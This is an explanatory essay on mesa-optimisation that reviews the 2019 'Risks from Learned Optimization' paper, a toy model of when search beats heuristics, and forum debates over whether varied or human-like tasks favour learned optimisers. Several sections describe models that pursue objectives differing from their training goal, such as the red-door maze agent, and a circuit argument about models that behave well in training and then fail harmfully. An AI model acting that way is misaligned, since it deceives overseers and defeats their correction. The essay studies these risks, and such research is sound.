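# Which tasks make mesa-optimisation likely: task structure, closeness to human work, and how far the argument can be trusted

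## What mesa-optimisation is, and where the claim about tasks comes from

Mesa-optimisation occurs when a machine-learning model produced by an optimisation process runs an optimisation process of its own. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper written with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. According to the discussion forum LessWrong's entry on the subject, a similar idea appeared in a mailing-list thread in 2003. Later writers used the term "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it made a kind of algorithm sound like a person.

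In their paper, they asked when a trained model will be an optimiser and, if it is one, what it will optimise for. As part of their answer to the first question, they suggested that some training tasks make a learned optimiser more likely than others do.

### How training makes a model

A neural network is a very large formula that turns an input into an output. It contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and nobody writes these by hand. Training sets them, usually by gradient descent. A cost function J measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and the training program moves every parameter θ a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

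θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ

Here ε sets the size of the step, and the program repeats the step many times. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the procedure to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by putting down a ball and repeatedly letting it roll a little, then stopping it. The ball may come to rest in a dip that isn't the deepest. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should work internally. It can arrive at any internal arrangement that lowers the cost, provided that a path of small improvements leads there.

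In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, and a program returns a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Language models mostly learn by next-word prediction, in which the network receives some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word that actually followed.

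After training, the parameters normally stay fixed and the network runs in passes. In each pass, numbers enter at the first layer, each layer transforms them, and an answer comes out at the last. A single pass has a limited number of steps, which limits how many alternatives a network could work through before it answers. A language model makes one pass for each word or fragment of a word, and its output becomes part of the next input, so it can carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes. Hubinger and colleagues discussed an older design with a comparable property, the recurrent network, which carries internal results from one time step to the next. They expected that training would find a learned optimiser more easily if the network could save and recall information.

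### Being optimised and optimising

Under the 2019 definition, a system is an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A route planner fits this definition, and so does gradient descent, which searches through possible parameters for those with a low loss.

The *base optimiser* is the training process, and the *base objective* is the measure it uses to select a model, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. If the model that training finds is also an optimiser, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the criterion it uses to choose among its own possible outputs is its *mesa-objective*. The prefix comes from a Greek word that the authors took to mean "below", the counterpart of "meta". Programmers do not write down the mesa-objective as they do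 the base objective; it is whatever objective happened to produce good performance during training.

Hubinger and colleagues call a neural network a mesa-optimiser when the algorithm it implements is a search. The term refers to the whole network, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside it. A network can instead run on heuristics, which are learned rules that lead from a situation to an output without comparing options. To illustrate what search inside a network might look like, they point to TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system designed by Farquhar and colleagues. TreeQN works through a tree of possible future states in its own internal representation before it estimates the value of an action. Its designers built this tree into the system, whereas in a mesa-optimiser training alone would have produced something similar.

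Whether a system is an optimiser depends on this inner working, not on what the system achieves. The standard example is a bottle cap, which Filan used in a 2018 blog post and credited to Abram Demski. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticised definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower without it. By such a definition, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because far less water would stay in without it. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs for one that holds water. Similarly, Filan's bank balance would be much lower without his liver, though nobody would call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. He concluded that a good definition has to refer to the algorithm a system runs. When he looked back on the post later, he knew of no definition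 that met this requirement.

So something can be heavily optimised without optimising for anything itself. It can also optimise for something other than what its maker selected it for, which the 2019 paper illustrates with human evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, pursue no goals and only carry out heuristics that selection has tuned. Humans do plan towards goals, but they seldom care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide to have no children. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, writes in his essay *Utility ≠ Reward* that if people did care about replication directly, donating sperm and eggs would be far more mainstream than it is. In the paper's terms, evolution is the base optimiser, and human brains are mesa-optimisers whose objectives differ from what evolution selected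 for.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their definition of an optimiser requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is hard to say where in nature genetic fitness would be represented. A later forum essay, *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, starts from the same definition and urges people to be much more careful with the comparison. Evolution also differs from gradient descent in what it selects. It selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues think this bottleneck pushes brains towards compact, general procedures such as search. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly and has no such bottleneck. If they are right, the human case somewhat overstates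 how likely ordinary training is to produce learned optimisers.

### Reading a network's internal activity

Because the definition concerns internal structure, good performance alone cannot show that a network searches. A large enough store of heuristics might produce the same moves or sentences. Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and they have two main tools for doing so.

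A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains, separately from the network, to predict some property from those activations. The term comes from Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 used linear classifiers to measure how well information could be read from different layers, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). For example, a researcher could record a maze-solving network's activations at the first step, train a probe on them to predict which turn the network will take five steps later, and test the probe on new mazes. If the probe does well, the first-step activations contain information about the later turn.

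Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations while the network is running, for example by replacing the pattern that stands for a left turn with the pattern for a right turn, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

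Probing and intervention can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the parts of the network's activity that correspond to the objects, yet swapping those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The method used to fit the probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the most familiar way to fit a line to data, could decode a quantity and still pick out a direction in the activations that failed the intervention test, even in a small network for which the researchers had exhaustive data.

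An intervention can show that some piece of activity matters, but not what information the activity carries. Mesa-optimisation is harder still to show, because a network may hold and use a plan without having compared it with any other. To establish search in the 2019 sense, a researcher would need to find the alternatives and the objective that scores them, and show that the output depends on the scores.

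### Tic-tac-toe, the savanna and the courtroom

Hubinger and colleagues had no evidence of this sort and did not claim any. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of examples. Their discussion of tasks opens with two cases. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a short list of simple rules gives perfect play, starting with completing your own line if you can and then blocking your opponent's if you must. Once a network has learned these rules, it would gain nothing by searching. Human survival in the savanna, by contrast, "did seem to benefit from mesa-optimization".

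The contrast is intuitive, but it leaves open which feature of the savanna is responsible. Life there is varied, and no fixed list of rules would cover the weather, the predators and the search for food. It is also full of other people, whose intentions a person has to anticipate. The paper treats variety and people separately. The authors give a small mathematical model of variety, in which search at runtime becomes more worthwhile as the number of distinct situations grows. They discuss people in a short passage on "human modeling". Humans often act as optimisers, they argue, so a system that can reason about humans can probably reason about optimisation, and it could then use the same machinery to do its own optimising. They add that predicting human behaviour might require something close to human judgement inside the model, "complete with internal motives".

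The claim about distinctly human tasks came from a comment thread about that passage. The authors had also published the paper as a sequence of forum posts, and under the post on tasks one of them, Mikulik, objected that the passage "annoyingly conflates two senses of human modelling" (his comment appears on the LessWrong page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). A model might represent people as a source of information for its task, or it might itself come to reason as a person does, with human-like goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who gave feedback on earlier drafts of the paper, asked whether the idea of a human-like reasoner assumed that the base objective was to predict human behaviour, in which case it would not apply to most objectives. Mikulik agreed that it probably would not. But he thought it more likely to apply the closer a task came to something distinctly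 human, and he found it "not implausible" for judgements in criminal court cases and the writing of fiction. He called this "a pretty speculative argument, even for this sequence".

The entire original case is a few sentences in reply to a question, and its central claim is worded as a double negative. As an author, Mikulik is a good source on what the passage was meant to convey, but his authorship makes the claim little more likely to be true.

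So there are two separate arguments. The argument from task structure is that when a task presents more kinds of situation than training can prepare answers for, training tends to favour a model that works out its answers by search. The argument from closeness to human work is that when the task is to produce what human judgement would produce, reasoning towards goals as a human would may be a good way for a model to do it.

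Either would matter because a model might optimise when nobody meant it to, and developers might not notice. In 2018, Filan described a programmer who trains a controller by reinforcement learning, unaware that it chooses its actions by optimising some measure. That measure has so far matched the reward, but the programmer then deploys the controller in a setting where the two diverge. The 2019 paper gives a toy example with mazes. All the exit doors in training are red, and the agent is rewarded for reaching them. In mazes with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate competently to the red objects instead.

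The authors described the conditions that lead training to find mesa-optimisers as "very poorly understood" and their own work as "still only speculative". Some later writing is less cautious. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists tasks that call for planning and pressure towards compact models among the forces that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems".

The two arguments also lead to different advice. If variety favours search, developers can lower the risk by keeping each system to a restricted task, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many specialised services instead of one general system. If closeness to human judgement also favours search, restriction helps less, because a system that only predicted the sentences judges give in criminal cases would be highly specialised but still a candidate for mesa-optimisation.

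## Why varied, branching tasks might favour a learned optimiser

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and for most tasks nearly all possible policies are bad. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires narrowing down the possible policies by at least a certain amount. Training can do this beforehand by tuning the network's parameters, or the network can do part of it at runtime by choosing among its own possible actions.

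When "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out, developers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them. The paper suggests that this favoured doing nearly all the work in training, which yields a network of heuristics. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions, because the best programs for them combined learned heuristics with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores many possible continuations before each move. The paper attributes this to the "diverse, branching nature" of such games. Players soon reach positions that nobody has seen before, and each move opens up many others. Training has to find rules that will hold in any of those positions, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one.

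### The toy model

To make the comparison precise, the authors measure optimisation power in bits. One bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits pick out one policy from about a thousand, and twenty bits pick out one from about a million. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different instances of the task, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- P is the total optimisation power that training applies, in bits. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
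- x is the optimisation power that the trained network applies to each instance at runtime. A network of pure heuristics has x = 0.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to find a network capable of x.

After paying for the search, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning heuristics. Because no two instances share a policy, it has to divide these bits among all N instances, and each receives (P − f(x))/N. The network's own search runs afresh on whichever instance comes up, so it adds the full x every time. If training selects the network that brings the most optimisation power to each instance, then it selects

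x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

where f(x) cannot exceed P.

The paper gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones to show how the formula behaves. Let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, so each bit of search requires 50 bits of training. If all of P goes towards search, x = 20.

| Number of instances (N) | Bits per instance, heuristics only | Bits per instance, full optimiser |
|---|---|---|
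| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Moving 50 bits of training from heuristics to search takes 50/N bits from each instance and gives one bit back to each, so it is a net gain only when N is above 50.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" adds that a network has limited computation at runtime, which puts a ceiling on x, the number of bits that search contributes to each instance. The best arrangement can then be a mixture of search and heuristics. A network that searches by scoring candidates one at a time needs about a thousand candidates to get ten bits. If that is the most it can manage, the best arrangement at N = 100 is to spend 500 bits on search and 500 on heuristics. Each instance then gets 15 bits, ten from the search and five from the heuristics.

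Hubinger and colleagues conclude that x "will dominate" as environments become more diverse. A reader questioned this wording on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues), the forum post version of this part of the paper. The reply was that the whole expression tends to x as N goes to infinity. This doesn't show whether N is large enough in any real training task for x to dominate.

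It is also not obvious how to count N, and the authors call their definition "somewhat vague". They give the example of one environment that always has the same broad features but random details, and another that has two very different categories, each fairly uniform. It is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest imagining that variety changes at only one level and stays constant at the others. Experimenters can do roughly this by changing the number of training tasks and keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

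It was also hard to say how many bits of optimisation gradient descent applies, meaning how many times it halves the space of possible networks. One commenter in the thread proposed using the share of all parameter settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 2ᵏ does, training has applied k bits. The commenter conceded that a continuous space has no size in the sense this requires.

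### Two assumptions that carry the result

The model assumes that every instance needs its own policy from scratch. A commenter on the forum version pointed to pre-training, in which developers train a system on a broad range of data so that it can pick up a specific task from a few examples. There, having more tasks makes the general training more worthwhile. The commenter's example was GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text.

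Suppose, keeping the invented figures, that a tenth of the tuning is useful in every instance and only the rest has to be divided. Heuristics alone then give each instance at least 100 bits however large N becomes, while the full optimiser still gives 20. If each bit gained from search takes 50 bits of tuning, a shared portion of just 2 per cent is enough to prevent the switch at any N. How much the situations have in common therefore matters more than how many there are, and a task can look highly varied even when a fairly small set of rules covers most of it.

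The other assumption is that f(x), the difficulty of finding a network that searches, is the same for simple and varied environments. The reason given is that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks alike everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless the only optimisers are things like AIXI, an idealised agent that needs unlimited computation. Humans would not count as optimisers by that standard. A practical search has to include knowledge about the domain, or it will redo work that training has already done.

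The commenter's examples came from the theory of computation. The satisfiability problem is to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. This is hard in general but easy if each clause of the formula contains at most two terms. Likewise, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the network's links are directed and form no loops. A search procedure is efficient because it exploits such structure, and a more varied environment may contain more kinds of it.

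If the cost of search does rise with N, the conclusion can disappear. Let f(x) = 2Nx. Each instance then receives

(P − 2Nx)/N + x = P/N − x

which is largest at x = 0. However varied the environment, the optimiser never pays.

A co-author of the paper replied that the difficulty of obtaining a given amount of optimisation would certainly vary with the environment, and that the question was how much. He suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimisation they require, and less in this difficulty. The paper's footnote therefore says that the difficulty should be "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter had "the opposite intuition quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement.

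A compromise between the two positions shows that they disagree about how much domain knowledge search needs for each instance. Suppose each bit of search requires 50 bits for the general machinery plus c bits of domain knowledge for each of N instances, so that f(x) = (50 + cN)x. If c is below 1, the switch to search comes at N = 50/(1 − c), which is 100 when c is 0.5 and 500 when c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the switch never comes. Neither side estimated anything like c, and without an estimate the model cannot establish that variety favours search in a given case. It does identify what to measure, which is how many extra bits a useful search needs for each new kind of situation.

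### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that can apply even when tasks are not varied. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and some tasks need a policy that would be very long if written out in full. A network can be simpler if it stores a procedure for finding such a policy instead of the policy itself.

The paper's example is a single long maze. To store the route, a network has to record every turn, so a route with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits. A program that can search any maze for a route has the same length however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on one maze might therefore produce a network that can solve all mazes. This counts against the paper's suggestion that developers restrict each system to a narrow task, since here even the narrowest possible task could lead to search.

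They expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary widely and the high-level structure stays the same. Chess has a vast number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them. At the other extreme, randomly assigned labels have no structure that a network could compress.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a forum post, disputes this argument's notion of simplicity. The length of a program has nothing to do with how long it runs. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is usually worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network of fixed size, which might have 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step,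 and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better policy directly.

This objection looks strong for the single maze. A network with millions of parameters can easily store 1,000 turns, and it gains nothing by finding the route again on every run. The post does allow that training might favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random each time. Search carries little penalty there because there are no shortcuts, so a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. Where compression still favours search, then, it does so largely because the task varies.

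In the post, "search" means evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose statement of the compression argument the post quotes, objected that this was too narrow. He counts as a search process anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. He argued that trying out actions one by one is only the crudest way to do this, and that people working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The post's author agreed that people work this way, but concluded that if they weigh only a few dozen possibilities directly, their thinking is "not very search-like".

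Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word "optimisation" means. Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. The 2019 definition sets no minimum number of candidates. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, suggests that researchers should expect to find a "messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities". It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a tree search and relies on intuition formed by years of slower searching. A network like this would be hard to classify under the 2019 definition, and the mixtures in the toy model suggest that such cases could be common.

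### What the training process has to allow

A task can favour search without training producing a network that searches, because gradient descent needs a path of small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition *reachability* and warn that a large part of an optimisation algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance. For instance, a network that can list its options but cannot score them may do no better than one that can do neither. The toy model leaves out this difficulty by assuming that training can produce any amount of search.

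Greater network capacity makes search possible but also less necessary. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimiser, and designs that permit a wider range of computations make it more likely that the networks training could find include one. "Risks from Learned Optimization" mentions recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, which have a memory they can read and write. But a small network has to fit as much performance as it can into limited space, which favours compressed policies such as search.

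Developers can deliberately favour simplicity by penalising large parameters or by making different parts of the network share the same ones. The architecture also contributes, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour learned optimisers and a penalty on running time to work against them, because a network with little time to compute does better if its answers are already worked out. Memory helps a learned optimiser by giving the network longer to compute before it must answer.

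Developers could also build a search procedure into the system and have the network supply only the objective or the evaluations. In a chess program with a built-in tree search, a second search inside the network would add less. Building in the search might therefore reduce the chance of an unplanned optimiser, though the system as a whole would still be optimising for a learned objective.

### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

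If time pressure works against learned optimisers, enough of it might rule them out altogether. The paper considers this possibility for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. The paper conjectures that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. The intuition is that a search always ends in some particular output, so a circuit could leave out the search and produce that output directly.

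Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already asked whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons", the older term for learned optimisers. In *Open question*, he explained why this would be hard to prove. The natural approach is to take a circuit that contains a daemon and show how to remove it, leaving a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. But if the daemon is hidden well enough, no efficient procedure can remove it. He wrote that this "rules out most of the obvious strategies".

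Hubinger took up a version of the question in September 2019, three months after the paper. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, he asked whether the fastest solution to a task could be a deceptive one, meaning roughly a model that behaves well in training and then fails harmfully elsewhere. He argued that it could, under two assumptions:

1. For some family of tasks, the fastest method is to search for a good policy and then run it. A task in the family might be to classify an image according to a set of training examples that comes with it.
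2. On at least one task in the family, this search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then combined the whole family of tasks into one large task, whose starting situation determines which of the original tasks the circuit faces. The smallest circuit for the large task is the smallest circuit for the family, so it also searches for a policy and finds the deceptive policy on the bad task.

Hubinger says in a footnote that the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table when there are few problems to cover. But a table grows with every problem added, while a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of time per problem, so beyond some number of problems the table needs the larger circuit. The toy model has the same structure, in that search takes a fixed amount of resources while stored answers take more as variety increases.

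The main objection was to the first assumption. A commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because nobody can write a program that does it directly, and that such a program would be faster if somebody could write it. The smallest circuit is by definition the best one that exists, even if nobody could find it, so it might work out which task it faces and then run a policy stored for that task. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. He would be surprised if anything did much better than gradient descent on a large enough collection of such functions. The commenter accepted that a simple lookup table would fail there, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

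A second commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the premise about search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit, whatever made the first circuit deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but defended the discussion of search as the reason to think its assumptions are true. The proof therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the 2019 conjecture. Anyone who believes that the smallest circuit never searches will reject the first assumption, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. The result also applies only indirectly to real networks because, as a commenter who also wrote *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* pointed out, gradient descent does not look for minimal circuits. It holds the amount of computation fixed and adjusts the parameters.

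### Could heuristics be enough?

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued that a network trained to play chess well, without a built-in search, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. This claim led to the longest dispute in the thread under it. A commenter replied that with unlimited room the network could be a lookup table of perfect moves, and a footnote assuming reasonable limits on computation was then added. He also disagreed with the claim itself, because he expected that a very big bundle of heuristics could play chess well, given a large enough network and enough training. He thought that AlphaZero, which combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search, might already do so with its search switched off.

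One author believed that AlphaZero without its search played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman. He suspected that the network was already doing some searching internally and would have to do more to match the full program. He thought that heuristics do well, adding some optimisation does better, and adding more does better still. The commenter made the stronger claim that heuristics were enough for "arbitrary levels of performance". If a network did turn out to search, he suspected that training a larger one in the same way would produce a network that did not.

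Another participant offered a game as a counterexample. It starts with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds either A or B to the string, then replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function whose output has no usable relation to its input. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. A one-player version starts with a random string.

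No rule of thumb can help here, because nothing about a position indicates whether it is a good one. In the one-player version, a player choosing at random will win about half the time, while one who works through all 1,024 sequences of ten choices will almost always find a winning one. The commenter conceded the point and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he said he didn't "yet know how to define".

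The concession weakens his argument somewhat, since a claim about realistic tasks is hard to test until somebody says which tasks those are. But the game is also weaker evidence for the other side than it first seems. It shows that playing well can require search, but not that training would find a network that searches. The property that defeats heuristics in this game also makes such a network hard for training to reach. To search, the network would have to compute the hash function exactly, and a nearly correct version is worthless, so there is no obvious path of small improvements.

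A third participant suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The commenter answered that humans learn reasonably well without searching, "depending on how loose you are with your definition". The reply described a child playing logic puzzles. In a new game, she tries random moves and backtracks. Later she starts to recognise solutions at sight, but when the puzzles get harder she has to return to trial and error. This looks like search, and the commenter agreed that it is for someone who knows the rules and can predict what each move will do. He added that people usually don't have such a good model of their situation.

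This last point limits the argument from variety more than the hash game supports it. The commenter had written that search generalises well only when a system can accurately determine its options, where each would lead, and how good the results would be. AlphaZero can do this from the start because its designers gave it the rules of the game. A learned optimiser in an unfamiliar situation would have to work these things out itself, and if its predictions are wrong, searching harder may only lead it to a plan that exploits the errors. Variety should therefore favour search most where the situations are new but the rules that govern them stay the same, as in chess and mazes. The savanna meets this condition less clearly. Its physics is constant, but the animals that live there aren't given the rules, and much of what humans there have to predict is the behaviour of other people.

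The commenter's own examples were the video games Dota and StarCraft, in which players cannot see the whole map and the consequences of an action are hard to simulate. The leading systems for these games, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, had no built-in tree search like AlphaZero's, and he took their success as evidence that training can do most of the optimising even for complicated games. But he added that either system might contain a learned optimiser, and that nobody could tell because the networks were opaque. Researchers have since looked for search inside smaller game-playing networks, whose activity they can examine directly.

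## Why tasks close to human judgement might favour one too

Much of what a savanna animal or a StarCraft player has to predict is what others will do. Hubinger and colleagues thought that tasks which benefit from modelling people are more likely to produce mesa-optimisers. They included some tasks that don't visibly involve people, because if humans produced the training data, a network that captures how humans think can make a good first guess at what the data will contain.

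Mikulik objected that this confuses treating people as part of the network's surroundings, as a driver treats pedestrians, with reasoning as a person does. He mentioned criminal judgements and fiction only in connection with reasoning like a person.

### Reusing the machinery for predicting people

Suppose a network that drives a car has to predict where a pedestrian hurrying to the station will cross. It could do this by comparing the routes open to her and picking the quickest. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that does this could probably reuse the procedure to choose its own route.

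A commenter on the forum version of the paper tested this by replacing "optimisation" with other words. Being able to reason about photosynthesis does not make a system able to photosynthesise. Arithmetic was a less clear case because the rules carry over, but the commenter thought that reasoning abstractly about arithmetic probably takes different machinery from doing a particular sum, especially in a neural network. The commenter also wondered whether optimisation might be different from these examples because it is so general.

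Optimisation is a computation, so a network that simulates a search in full has carried one out. Photosynthesis is therefore a weak counterexample, because it makes sugar, which no computation does. Arithmetic is a closer comparison, since anyone can tell that the product of two odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. A network can sometimes predict an optimiser in a similar way, just as we can tell that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing any of its moves. Prediction takes a search only when the answer depends on details that no simpler method supplies. If nearly everyone hurrying to the station crosses at the same corner, the network can learn that corner without searching for the best route.

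A network that searches in order to predict people still needs a reason to use search to choose its own actions, and training that rewards only prediction doesn't provide one. A network that learns by reinforcement to act among people has to both predict them and choose its own actions, and it could save capacity by using one procedure for both. But another commenter, who had written a paper on systems with several parties, pointed out that any successful system in such a setting has to model the others, whatever they are. A chess program's opponent, for example, is an optimiser even if it is another program. The reuse argument therefore applies to any task that involves acting among optimisers, whether or not the work is distinctly human.

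### Containing an optimiser and being one

In the same thread, a commenter questioned how to classify such a network, which would use its optimisation machinery both to predict others and to plan for itself. The commenter argued that a policy which decides how to use an optimiser contains an optimiser but is not itself one. A co-author replied that the network would have learned the machinery along with everything else, so it could use the machinery for any purpose. The commenter had already understood this and still thought the distinction significant.

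The paper applies the word "mesa-optimiser" to the whole network, but that leaves open whether the objective must stay the same from one input to the next. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves in recorded chess games, including some in which a parent is letting a child win. It might search for winning moves when predicting a grandmaster and for moves that lose convincingly when predicting the parent. Its output depends on real searches, but the objective changes with the player. If a mesa-objective is whatever criterion picks the output on a given run, this network is a mesa-optimiser that gets a new objective for each player. If the criterion must stay the same, the network only contains a search. The risk described in the 2019 paper comes from lasting objectives, like that of the agent that keeps heading for red objects in every new maze.

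A network trained to imitate people might also contain an optimiser with lasting aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, doubt that such an optimiser would survive training. They consider a network in which one part predicts what a human would do and another part decides whether to pass the prediction on. To keep training from changing it, the deciding part passes the prediction on every time. But a constant could do the same job, and the network would predict better if training put the deciding part's parameters to another use, such as spotting exceptions. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to gradually remove the deciding part. They concede that this depends on the network's architecture and that shared parameters complicate the argument.

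Their argument addresses an optimiser separate from the imitation, but Mikulik meant a network in which the imitation is itself the optimisation.

### Reasoning like a person

His argument needs five premises:

1. Training rewards the model for matching human output.
2. People produce that output by reasoning towards goals.
3. The best approximation to the output that the model can manage reproduces the reasoning.
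4. Gradient descent can find a model that does this.
5. The reproduced reasoning drives the model's own output, and is not just one of many simulations that the model can run.

Mikulik himself was unsure how likely the best approximation is to reproduce the reasoning. He also agreed with Shah that most training objectives do not reward matching human output. He called a human-like reasoner a mesa-optimiser only to the degree that it is an optimiser.

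That last qualification is important. Mikulik later asked Hubinger whether he used the term only for systems that carry out a search. Hubinger said he did, and that humans probably count but are "fairly non-central". A commenter on the forum version of the paper added that people don't seem to have a single objective. For example, somebody who wants a family may later decide to devote their life to public service. A network that reasoned like this would have aims, but a researcher looking for a single mesa-objective in it might not find one.

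Shah thought people should care less about search and worry mainly about systems that it makes sense to call goal-directed and whose goals differ from the base objective, however they work inside. Mikulik replied that this was what he usually meant by "mesa-optimiser", though strictly the definition didn't allow it. A network that reasoned like a person would clearly count on Shah's looser standard, but even if all five premises were true, it would be a borderline case on the 2019 definition.

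Language modelling gives some support to the premise that Mikulik doubted. In a separate discussion with Mikulik about whether trained models have to learn while they run, Hubinger suggested that a model predicting what a human will say next has to learn from the text what the human is trying to do "and then do that". Mikulik agreed, and imagined giving a language model some new mathematical definitions and asking it for an original proof. Because the proof is new, the model can't retrieve it from a store of earlier proofs and has to do something like the mathematics.

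The proof is hard to predict because it is new. Where people say much the same thing every time, a network can learn what they say without learning the reasoning. So tasks close to human work still need variety to favour a mesa-optimiser, but their closeness lets us guess what kind of optimiser training would find. A network that learns to search because its mazes vary could end up with any objective that fits the mazes, while one that learns to reason because human reasoning varies might adopt something like human goals.

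Human data could also make it easier for training to find such a network. In the hash game, a partly correct procedure was worthless, but human writing contains reasoning at every level of difficulty, and a network that can follow one step of an argument predicts better than one that can follow none. Gradient descent would then have a path of small improvements, though the path might lead to another way of predicting the same text.

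### Predicting people and being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it does lead elsewhere. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting human text is harder than being human (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models). Some web page probably lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The person who made the list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Likewise, anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which word a particular person will make up requires knowing a great deal about them.

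Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who correctly guesses the mistakes her character would make, without being as error-prone herself. Since prediction is a different task from being human, and a harder one, he concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

Commenters under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the title describes what GPTs are, while the argument is only about what their training rewards. One added that if the point is that GPTs think differently, it matters whether the task is different, but hardly whether it is harder. Another noted that difficulty depends on the standard of performance. No human could predict every next word on the internet almost perfectly, but people can predict well enough to pass for a typical person.

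The prime number example also shows less than it seems to. Imitation fails there because the text presents the answer in a different order from the one in which the writer found it. In a step-by-step proof, though, both the writer and the reader can derive each line from the lines above it. A network could therefore reproduce human reasoning in some texts and use quite different methods in others.

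Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't make learned optimisers less likely in general, since a harder task may call for more optimisation. In 2008 he argued that very good prediction sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, and that these decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. A network that made them by search would be a mesa-optimiser, though not a humanlike one. Cohen and Hutter set out this argument to rebut its conclusion that such a system would seek power. They dispute how much of the world the search would take into account, but not the claim that prediction can require such decisions.

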